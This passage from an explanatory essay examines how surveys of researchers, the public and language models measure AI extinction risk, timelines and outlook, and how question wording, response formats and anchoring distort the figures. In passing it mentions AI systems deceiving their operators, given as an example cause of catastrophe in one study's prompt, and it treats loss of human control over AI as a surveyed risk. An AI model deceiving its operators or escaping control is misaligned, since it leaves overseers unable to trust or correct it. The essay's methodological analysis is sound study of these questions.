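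The UCL question let researchers choose only one worry, so the 3% doesn't measure the probability of extinction or the share of researchers who take extinction seriously. It is compatible with ESPAI, in which 47% of those who saw the general version put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Someone can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about deepfakes, which are already here.

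The figure also depends on where the team drew the line between categories. "Alignment and control", meaning doubts about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0% of answers. "Advanced AI" had 2.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. An answer about humans gradually losing power to AI would fit ESPAI's definition of doom but not the UCL category of existential risk. Since one answer could count in several categories, the share that fell into at least one of these four is between 4% and about 10%, which is a small minority even at the top of the range.

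Closed questions give a different impression. In ESPAI, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. For every scenario, more than 30% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, including the one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. A list reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of, and lets them express concern about all of them without having to choose. Misinformation ranks high in both formats. It was third among the written answers the UCL team collected, and 86% of ESPAI respondents rated it a substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario.

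The surveys differed in whom they sampled as well as in format. The UCL team invited anyone who had posted a paper in certain AI-related categories since 2020, including scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, while ESPAI's respondents had published at leading AI venues. The UCL survey's response rate was also low, at 7.6%, and that includes everyone who started the questionnaire, which only about 5% finished.

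O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters and for leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The criticism is fair, because a survey that only asked for the probability of extinction wouldn't show that most researchers worry mainly about something else. But their own question can't show how many of the other 97% think extinction is a real possibility. They also found that 5% of researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

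Surveys of the public have the same problem. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), which describes an open-ended survey of about 1,500 adults, notes that the choice between free recall and ratings depends on what researchers want to know. Free recall shows which dangers are already on people's minds, since they can't pick an unfamiliar one from a list, while ratings show how people judge a danger once it has been pointed out. In an earlier open-ended survey that Rethink Priorities cites, only 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people included AI when asked to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were asked about AI directly, and their median estimate for it was two-fifths of their median for all causes.

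### When everything changes at once

Two surveys usually differ in wording, format and respondents at once. The Harvard event of March 2026 differed from ESPAI in all three, and its audience's median was about ten times that of the researchers ESPAI surveyed.

The organisers added an instruction to ESPAI's general version to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes the question conditional. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that governments step in, and that the risk is 50% if they don't and close to zero if they do. That person should answer about 25% to ESPAI's question and 50% to Harvard's. The instruction's effect on the audience's actual answers is unknown, because everyone received it.

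The answer formats also differed. ESPAI's respondents typed a number, while the Harvard audience chose among seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%". To calculate averages, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* counts each answer as the midpoint of its range. If ESPAI had used the same ranges, its median of 5% would have fallen in the 5% to 20% range and been counted as 12.5%, with no change in anyone's opinion. The ranges may also influence what people choose. The middle option, 40% to 60%, was described as "roughly a coin flip", and people with no firm opinion may choose it for that reason. Anyone who thought the risk was tiny could only choose "Under 5%", the same option as someone who thought it was 4%.

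The audience itself was probably the biggest difference. People had come to hear Nate Soares, president of MIRI, present the case of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the 2023 declaration that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which the survey quoted exactly. When asked about the same words, 70% of US voters agreed in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Wording can't explain those gaps, though some opinions may have changed between surveys.

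The ranges also affected the apparent size of the change during the evening. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean rose by only about six points, but the median moved from the 40% to 60% range to the 60% to 80% range, because in the middle of the scale it can't move by less than 20 points. Politeness may also explain some of the rise. Soares and the event's moderator, Greg Kestin, ran the survey themselves and acknowledge that people who have just listened to such a talk may feel pressure to report more worry, even anonymously.

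Most of the people who changed their estimates were newcomers to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that people who have not yet formed a view are the easiest to influence.

### Anchoring

A number people saw earlier can also shift their estimates, an effect called anchoring. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65, even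 though the wheel plainly had nothing to do with the United Nations. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the number they have seen and adjust towards a more plausible one, but stop too early. Another explanation is that wondering whether the answer could be 65 brings to mind facts that fit a high answer, which then shape the estimate. A third is that the first number changes what seems large or small. A 1-in-1,000 chance looks like a serious risk to someone who has just read about a 1-in-10-million chance, and this may partly explain the odds survey's results.

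A published p(doom) may contain information, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. Someone who knows little about AI and hears that Geoffrey Hinton considers 10% reasonable has a good reason to move towards 10%, and doing so isn't necessarily a bias. But readers are misled if they see this person's 10% listed beside Hinton's and treat the two as independent evidence.

Estimates of AI risk should be especially open to anchoring, because respondents have no past cases to count, will never receive a correction, and so have little to check a number they saw elsewhere against. They can also take published figures as a guide to which answers are respectable, such as the 10% that one person in the discussion of Rob Bensinger's survey expected from colleagues. A questionnaire can créate anchors too. Nearly all ESPAI respondents gave a probability for "extremely bad" results and answered one of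 the extinction questions, so whichever answer came first could have influenced the other.

Anchoring is hard to detect from the answers alone, because people also round. Almost everyone gives a round figure for the chance of doom, such as 5% or 10%, and some say 50% when they mean they have no idea. If many people answer 10%, they may have copied one another, or each may have rounded a vague sense of "unlikely, but not negligible" to the same number. A widely quoted estimate of 7% would make a better test, because few people would arrive at 7% by rounding, so a cluster there would suggest copying.

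The published ESPAI results are weak evidence against strong anchoring. When the organisers repeated the survey in December 2024, the 5% median from 2023 had been public for almost a year. If that figure had strongly anchored AI researchers' answers, the new median should have stayed near 5%, but it was 10%. However, many respondents may never have seen the earlier result, and others may have seen higher numbers elsewhere. A proper test would follow the wheel-of-fortune experiment: show different published estimates to randomly assigned groups of researchers, ask for their own estimates, and compare the groups.

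### Why do language models answer 10%?

Large language models learn from much of what people have written about AI risk, so their answers might reflect published estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put ESPAI's general question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026. The models had no web access. Kauk asked each for a probability, a range and a short explanation, and repeated every request five times.

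The models' median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question in 2023. The models referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of human writing, shaped by how developers train models to behave.

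That is a reasonable reading, but the study didn't test anchoring, because every model got the same prompt and it contained no estimate. A model can also choose a number first and then cite a poll to justify it. Polls could still have influenced the estimates in the other 82% of cases, where the explanations didn't cite one.

If the models were repeating a survey result, it is also unclear which one. The 2023 ESPAI question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 2024 round had a median of 10%, but its organisers published it only in September 2026, and half of the models had come out by early March. Many individuals had named 10% long before that, so the models may have picked up a common answer rather than a particular source. Repetition also does not easily explain why more expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheapest end of the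 price range to 13.2% at the most expensive end.

The prompt may have pushed the answers upwards. In a single message, Kauk asked the models for a probability and then for the most likely cause of a catastrophe from four options, each with examples such as engineered pathogens or AI systems that deceive their operators. The models therefore had the examples before they gave a probability. If detailed causes can raise researchers' estimates, they might raise a model's too. Kauk used only one prompt and suggests varying the wording in future. Researchers could test anchoring at the same time by adding a figure of 5% to some prompts and 50% to others. Testing whether published estimates shape the answers through training would be harder, because it would require training a model without those estimates.

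The models' agreement could still affect what people say. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk will probably get a figure near 10%, and Kauk warns that this may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. If that person later answers a survey or states a p(doom) in public, the chatbot's figure may anchor their estimate, which may then end up in the text that future models learn from. Newer models already agree more closely than older ones. The standard deviation of answers was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released since. Shared training data, including published estimates, is one possible reason.

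## What does a scale of AI capability measure?

A rating of how capable someone expects AI to become can combine four beliefs: what AI can do now, how fast it is improving, how far it will eventually go, and how widely people will use it. Suppose two people both answer 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. One thinks today's systems are already close to 6 and will soon stop improving, while the other thinks they are closer to 2 but expects decades of steady progress. If progress stalled tomorrow, the first person would keep the 6 and the second would have to lower it. A third person might expect AI that can do any job, but also laws and habits that keep it out of most workplaces, and choose 6 as a compromise.

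Survey designers can ask respondents to leave some of this out. ESPAI told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. For individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do the task in less than a year if it chose to. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated expert survey, also excluded adoption but set a stricter test. An AI system has to do the task about as reliably as a professional, and for no more than a professional would earn in the same time. A system that works one time in three could show that a task is nearly feasible in ESPAI's sense, but it would fail LEAP's test.

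Forecasts of AI's economic effects also depend on how widely AI is adopted, so they are a poor guide to what the forecaster thinks AI will be able to do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance that AI would make "moderate" or "rapid" progress by 2030, and even "moderate" meant AI that can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days. Yet the median economist expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year over the same period, slightly above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%. When the economists were told to assume rapid progress, their median forecast rose only to 3.3%.

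A growth forecast of 2.5% could therefore come from someone who expects weak AI, or from someone who expects AI to surpass people at most tasks while businesses take decades to adjust. Karger and colleagues asked for a separate forecast under each level of AI progress, so they could compare disagreement about how quickly highly capable AI would arrive with disagreement about what it would do to the economy. Disagreement about the economic effects was the main reason economists' long-run forecasts differed, and disagreement about timing mattered less.

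### Every task or every job

Answers to a question about capability alone can vary widely with how it describes the goal. ESPAI asked about two goals that sound almost the same. Machines reach "high-level machine intelligence" when they can do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. They reach "full automation of labour" when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

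Each respondent gave three pairs, each consisting of a year and a probability. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached a given probability.

| Goal | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) | 50% chance (2016 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
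| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines could do every task better than people, they could presumably do every occupation too, so the second goal shouldn't come much later than the first. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for the second goal was 69 years later. The gap was even larger in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

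*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations without choosing between them. The gap may be a pure framing effect, or respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could replace.

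The instruction about disruption seems too weak to explain the seven-decade gap, unless researchers think a disaster is very likely to halt science. The questions about particular jobs are a more likely explanation. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind, while someone asked about "every task" is more likely to rely on a general impression. In the previous section, people gave higher answers to a more detailed question about extinction, probably because the detail helped them imagine how it could happen. Here the detail may have helped them imagine why automation would be slow.

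The 2023 survey also produced a rough third estimate. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the typical area would need another 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years they gave for every task than to the 93 years for every occupation. But a typical research area will reach human level well before the most difficult one, so this estimate only weakly supports the earlier date.

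The answers also depended on whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities. Half the respondents saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half saw fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until each. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. The date of 2047 in the table combines the two groups, whose separate dates were about 2057 and 2040.

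Comparisons between rounds are safer. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022. Researchers' expectations almost certainly moved earlier between the two rounds, though no single date captures what they expect.

This is a problem for anyone who rates public figures by their timelines. Someone who says that machines will probably do everything better than people by 2050 sounds like an enthusiast, while someone who says that machines probably won't be able to do every job this century sounds like a sceptic. The average ESPAI forecast is consistent with both claims.

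### Slow, moderate or rapid

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a panel of 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. LEAP's organisers tried to avoid abstract definitions by describing three possible worlds at the end of 2030. The experts first saw these scenarios in mid-2025.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
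|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
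| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Can do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Can also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

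On average, the experts' answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

Soon after the report came out, a critic objected that even the lowest option assumes a lot of progress. Respondents couldn't choose "none of these", and calling such an ambitious scenario "slow" might persuade them that it was the least they should expect. The critic put the chance of AI gaining even the "slow" abilities by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. The critic also cited a forecasting website, where the median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, as evidence that the scenario wasn't a safe minimum.

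One of LEAP's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" covers anything slower than the description and "rapid" covers anything faster. The team also acknowledged in the instructions that AI might advance quickly in some areas and slowly in others. The author added that the team had designed the question for the middle of the range, and that some other LEAP questions covered the extremes better. The team had also tested a version that described current abilities, but longer questions tire people and can make their answers worse.

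The reply shows that a sceptic could answer the question, but not that readers could identify a sceptic from the answer. Someone who expects no progress has to choose "slow", as does someone who expects every detail of the slow scenario to come true. According to the same author, some people thought that the slow scenario had already happened by 2025. Murphy and colleagues summarised the scenario as a plateau near current levels. Because people disagreed about the present as well as the future, someone who thought the scenario's abilities were far out of reach could give the same answer as someone who thought AI already had them. The other questions in the portfolio help readers who look at all of them, but not those who see only the 28%.

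Later progress has undermined the critic's doubts about AI's programming ability. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Why a share of votes is not a probability

The same question had a second problem, which took longer to notice. The first version of the report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. The difference is like that between a candidate's share of the vote and their chance of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

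Someone who answers the question as written has to consider what the panel would say if progress is rapid and what it would say if it isn't. The average share to expect is

expected share = P(rapid) × (share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid) + P(not rapid) × (share choosing "rapid" if it is not).

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she expects to choose "rapid" is therefore 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

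Ben thinks the chance of rapid progress is 50%, but he has less faith in the panel. He expects 40% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, because many will be reluctant to use such a strong word, and 8% if it doesn't. His expected share is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 8% = 24%, the same as Anna's, even though he thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as she does. An expected share is only certain to equal the probability if every panellist would choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and none would when it isn't.

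The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. If they penalise the square of the error, Anna should answer 24%, her average. If they penalise the size of the error, she should answer 10%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the share will be exactly 10%. The critic who worked through this problem reported that LEAP uses squared errors, but doubted that many respondents calculated this in the middle of a long survey. Some probably just wrote down their own probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The 23% is therefore an average of answers to different questions, in unknown proportions.

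The organisers asked indirectly because they want to find out who forecasts well, and in 2030 there may be no objective way to decide which scenario came true. A panel vote gives them something to score forecasts against. One author also argued that the question separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert expects colleagues to say, but a single answer can't separate the two, as Anna and Ben show. The critic suggested asking people first for their own probability, and then for the share of the panel they would expect to agree if they turned out to be right. The organisers could still score forecasts of the panel's vote, and readers would learn what the experts believe.

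The institute corrected the report within about three weeks of its release. The new version says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute could not repair the data itself, but it pointed out that several kinds of evidence support each of the report's main findings, so the mistake made little difference to the report as a whole. That seems right. However, few other questions in the survey asked so directly about AI's general abilities, and people tend to quote figures like "a 23% chance of rapid progress" on their own.

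The economic survey used the same three scenarios but asked for probabilities. Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely a panel of experts was to judge each scenario the best match, and the average for "rapid" was 14.0%. This lower figure doesn't show that economists are more sceptical than LEAP's experts, who gave 23%, because a probability and a predicted share of votes can differ even if the two groups agree completely.

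### What changed by 2026

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It repeated the question about AI's overall impact by 2040, but not the one about whether progress would be slow, moderate or rapid. The impact question uses the "technological Richter scale", on which the writer Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

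Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from level 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

When experts change their scores, it is hard to tell which of their beliefs changed, because impact depends on all four things a capability score can mix. An expert might move from level 7 to level 8 after seeing a better model, or after seeing more colleagues use the old one. The scale also doesn't measure whether the impact is good, so people who expect paradise and people who expect extinction could both choose level 10.

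The panel also answered a question about AGI that resembles ESPAI's question about every task, but its goal is easier in most respects. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. ESPAI's goal covers every task, including physical work, at a lower cost than human workers. LEAP's goal is harder in one respect, because the system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile.

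The easier goal got the later date, the reverse of what one would expect. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. The overall chance reaches 50% when this conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That would be in the late 2050s, about a decade after ESPAI's 2047.

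This doesn't mean that experts became more sceptical between 2023 and 2026. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, and its question is about when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after AGI first exists. ESPAI's respondents had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Placing 2047 and 2050 on one timeline scale would make the two groups appear to agree almost perfectly, even though they answered different questions.

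### How a fixed scale ages

A scale can also become misleading over time even if its wording stays the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* included coding an entire payment-processing website from scratch among its 39 tasks. In 2023, the combined forecast gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do this by 2028. In late 2026, it is routine work for AI agents.

Suppose a scale from 1 to 10 puts the ability to build such a website at 7, and people rate how capable AI will be in 2030. In 2023, a 7 was a forecast of substantial progress. In 2026, even someone who believes that progress has just permanently stopped would have to answer 7, because AI can already build such a website. A person who moved from 5 to 7 between those years may seem to have become an enthusiast, but may only have noticed what AI can now do. A person who answered 7 both times went from expecting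 substantial progress to expecting none.

Scales that compare future AI with present AI have the opposite problem. "Much more capable than today's AI" was a weaker prediction in 2023 than in 2026, because AI in 2023 was weaker. Someone who gave that answer in both years raised their expectations without changing their answer. LEAP's scenarios partly avoid this by fixing the comparison to 2025. For example, an AI-generated song has to match what major record labels released that year, however good AI music later becomes.

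A scale with a maximum score can also stop distinguishing between forecasts as AI approaches that maximum. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best AI had solved 19% of them when LEAP's organisers wrote their first questions in 2025. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. At the time, these forecasts distinguished people who expected fast progress from people who expected less. But the question asks for the highest score any AI model will have achieved, so a sensible forecast can't be lower than the current record. Once the record is 90%, which Murphy and colleagues treat as the point of saturation, every sensible forecast is between 90% and 100%, whether the forecaster expects superhuman mathematicians or no further progress.

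A yes-or-no milestone becomes useless even more abruptly. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each, and six were then still open. A "yes" to that question shows high expectations only until AI helps to solve one of them, after which it shows only that the respondent knows this has happened.

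The evaluator METR measures capability on a scale with no upper limit. It estimates the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. Forecasts on this scale can still go out of date quickly. When LEAP's 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already in the range experts had forecast for December. A panellist who answered "3 hours" in April was predicting that the record would double by the end of the year, but by the survey's last day the same answer was below the existing record.

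## What does a scale from pessimism to optimism leave out?

ESPAI's outlook question asks researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to judge how good or bad its overall impact on humanity will be in the long run. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

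In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of 2,704 respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

A question about optimism alone doesn't show how many optimists also see a real chance of extinction. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling firm, for example, 20% were "extremely optimistic" about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 52% were "somewhat optimistic". The total of 72% is close to ESPAI's 68%, but the survey doesn't separate the optimists who see that risk from those who don't.

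A p(doom) on its own doesn't show changes in how likely people think extremely good outcomes are. Between ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 rounds, the median probability researchers gave to extremely good outcomes fell from 20% to 10%, while their median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%.

Even all five medians together don't describe a typical researcher. For academics in 2023, the medians were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, from the best outcome to the worst. They add up to only 75% because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person.

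### Two ways to score zero

The simplest way to turn five probabilities into one outlook score is to number the outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad, and take an average weighted by probability. Suppose Clara answers 45%, 5%, 0%, 5% and 45%. Her score is

0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−2) = 0.

Daniel puts 100% on "more or less neutral", so his score is also 0. Clara thinks AI will almost certainly transform the world but has no idea whether for better or worse, while Daniel thinks it will make little difference overall. Clara's probability of something like extinction is 45%, and Daniel's is zero. Reporting the standard deviation of each person's answer would show the difference. It is 1.92 for Clara, close to the maximum of 2, and zero for Daniel.

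Psychologists have found the same problem in ratings of feelings. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) compared attitudes to robots and staplers. In a pilot study, 39 people rated the word "robot" at 4.03 and "stapler" at 4.10 on a scale from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). In the main experiment, 45 people also rated the two about equally, but reported far more mixed feelings about robots than about staplers. *Beyond the bipolar* reports that some people who choose the middle of such a scale say afterwards that their feelings were mixed.

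Researchers can detect mixed feelings by asking how positive something is and, separately, how negative it is. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* gives the most common formula for combining the two ratings:

ambivalence = (positive + negative) / 2 − |positive − negative|.

If we put in the total probabilities of good and bad outcomes, Clara gets (50 + 50) / 2 − 0 = 50 and Daniel gets 0.

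Strictly speaking, though, Clara is uncertain rather than ambivalent. She expects either a very good future or a very bad one, while someone with mixed feelings about a robot sees good and bad in the same machine. ESPAI's question records uncertainty well but can hide ambivalence. Someone who is sure that AI will cure most diseases and also ruin most democracies might decide that the two cancel out and give the same answer as Daniel, 100% on "more or less neutral".

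Scoring outcomes from +2 to −2 also treats flourishing as being as good as extinction is bad, and extinction as only twice as bad as an "on balance bad" outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* uses a weighted sum to arrange respondents by overall optimism in a chart, and the order in any such chart can depend on the weights. Suppose Ella gives 90% to "on balance good" and 10% to "extremely bad", and Frank gives 60% to "on balance good" and 40% to neutral. Ella scores 0.7 and Frank 0.6, so she seems slightly more optimistic. If extinction counts as −10 instead of −2, her score drops to −0.1 and his stays at 0.6.

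There is no neutral way to choose these weights. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what an imaginary planner who cares about human welfare should do about AI that could bring either enormous wealth or extinction. If the planner has a realistic dislike of risk, they would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk can't be eliminated. The potential wealth can outweigh the danger only if greater wealth keeps adding to people's wellbeing without limit. Two people could therefore agree on all five of ESPAI's probabilities and still disagree about whether the forecast is hopeful.

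### The same 5% from opposite beliefs

An outlook score also depends on what people think AI will be able to do, unless they are told, as in ESPAI, to assume that highly capable AI will exist.

Suppose one person thinks superhuman AI has a 10% chance of ever being built and, if built, would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. Another is certain it will be built but puts the risk at 5%. If we assume for simplicity that there is no risk without superhuman AI, both have a p(doom) of 5%.

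Now suppose a breakthrough convinces everyone that superhuman AI is coming. The first person's p(doom) rises to 50%, while the second person's stays at 5%. The first person has changed their mind only about capability, because they already thought superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous. But they may seem to have turned from an optimist into a pessimist.

Although the scale puts the two people at the same 5%, they would also respond to different arguments. Evidence that AI progress is about to stall or that AI is easy to control would reassure the first person. The second person would have good reason to support safety research but less reason to oppose building AI.

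Simon Fraser University partly separates such people by grouping public figures according to whether they think outside control of AI is adequate. That is closer to a belief about how dangerous powerful AI would be than to one about whether it will arrive.

The assumption that there is no other risk matters most for people who doubt that superhuman AI is coming. Suppose the first person also sees a 2% risk of catastrophe from weaker AI. Their p(doom) is then 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 6.8%, and more than a quarter of it comes from weaker AI. The second person's estimate is still 5%, because they are certain that superhuman AI will arrive.

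### Two people on a two-axis chart

On a chart of capability against outlook, these two people would be at the same height but on opposite sides. Real people are harder to place because they rarely say clearly where they stand on both axes.

Yann LeCun can serve as the capability sceptic. In a January 2024 interview quoted by *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, he compared regulating AI out of fear of superhuman intelligence to "regulation of transatlantic flights at near the speed of sound in 1925". Airliners later crossed the Atlantic at nearly that speed, so the comparison is about timing. LeCun therefore belongs at the top left if the horizontal axis measures how soon AI will become powerful, and at the top right if it measures how powerful AI will eventually be.

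Marc Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that AI "may cause the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time", with record growth in jobs and wages. This clearly puts him at the top. The web page's editors used the same sentence to rate him "Little chance" on whether AI will automate most human labour, which would put him on the left. *VET* (Morris, 2026) puts Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* at the top right, among writings that expect very capable AI and rapid progress. Both placements are reasonable, because Andreessen expects AI to be powerful enough to transform the economy but not to take most people's jobs.

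Morris, a computer scientist, names the four corners of her chart AI Hype (top right), AI Doom (bottom right), AI Denial (bottom left) and AI Normalcy (top left). The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who call language models "synthetic text-extruding machines", are in the Denial corner. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who titled one post "Turns out Generative AI was a scam", is there too. Bender and Hanna doubt that any computer system can be intelligent, while Marcus thinks the current technical approach will fail and prefers one that builds in explicit knowledge and logic. A new approach might move Marcus to the right of the chart, but probably not Bender and Hanna.

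People can be pessimistic about AI because they expect it to fail or because they expect it to succeed too well. If employers use hiring software that judges applicants badly, its mistakes do harm. Morris sees a conflict in claiming both that AI doesn't work and that it will do great harm, but both can be true. A single scale from pessimism to optimism would put Bender near Eliezer Yudkowsky, although they disagree about almost everything AI can do.

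Like other capability scales, Morris's horizontal axis combines how well AI works with how quickly it will improve and spread. She combines them because they usually go together, but acknowledges that Normalcy is an exception. Her main example of Normalcy is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who accept that AI is useful but expect it to take decades to spread, as electricity did.

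A single dot can't show uncertainty on either axis. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. A dot at 2034 would not show the 18 years between his 25% and 75% dates.

Dario Amodei poses the same problem on the outlook axis as Clara. Morris counts *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on how well AI could turn out, as Hype, but he also signed the 2023 declaration on extinction, which she discusses under Doom. These placements are consistent because she is classifying arguments rather than people. Averaging them into one dot for Amodei would put him halfway up the right-hand side, with people who expect very powerful AI to have fairly mild effects. Neither document suggests that he expects this.

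### Equal steps and unequal probabilities

Suppose a scale has ten equal steps, the first for probabilities below 10%, the second for 10% up to 20%, and so on. The table shows where some estimates fall on this scale. The last column gives their log-odds, which space the estimates differently.

| Estimate | Probability | Step out of ten | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 (XPT) | 0.38% | 1 | −2.42 |
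| AI experts, extinction by 2100 (XPT) | 3% | 1 | −1.51 |
| AI researchers, extinction or disempowerment (ESPAI, 2023) | 5% | 1 | −1.28 |
| Made-up example | 9% | 1 | −1.00 |
| Made-up example | 11% | 2 | −0.91 |
| AI safety leaders, extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 3 | −0.48 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, as Field gives it | 99% | 10 | 2.00 |
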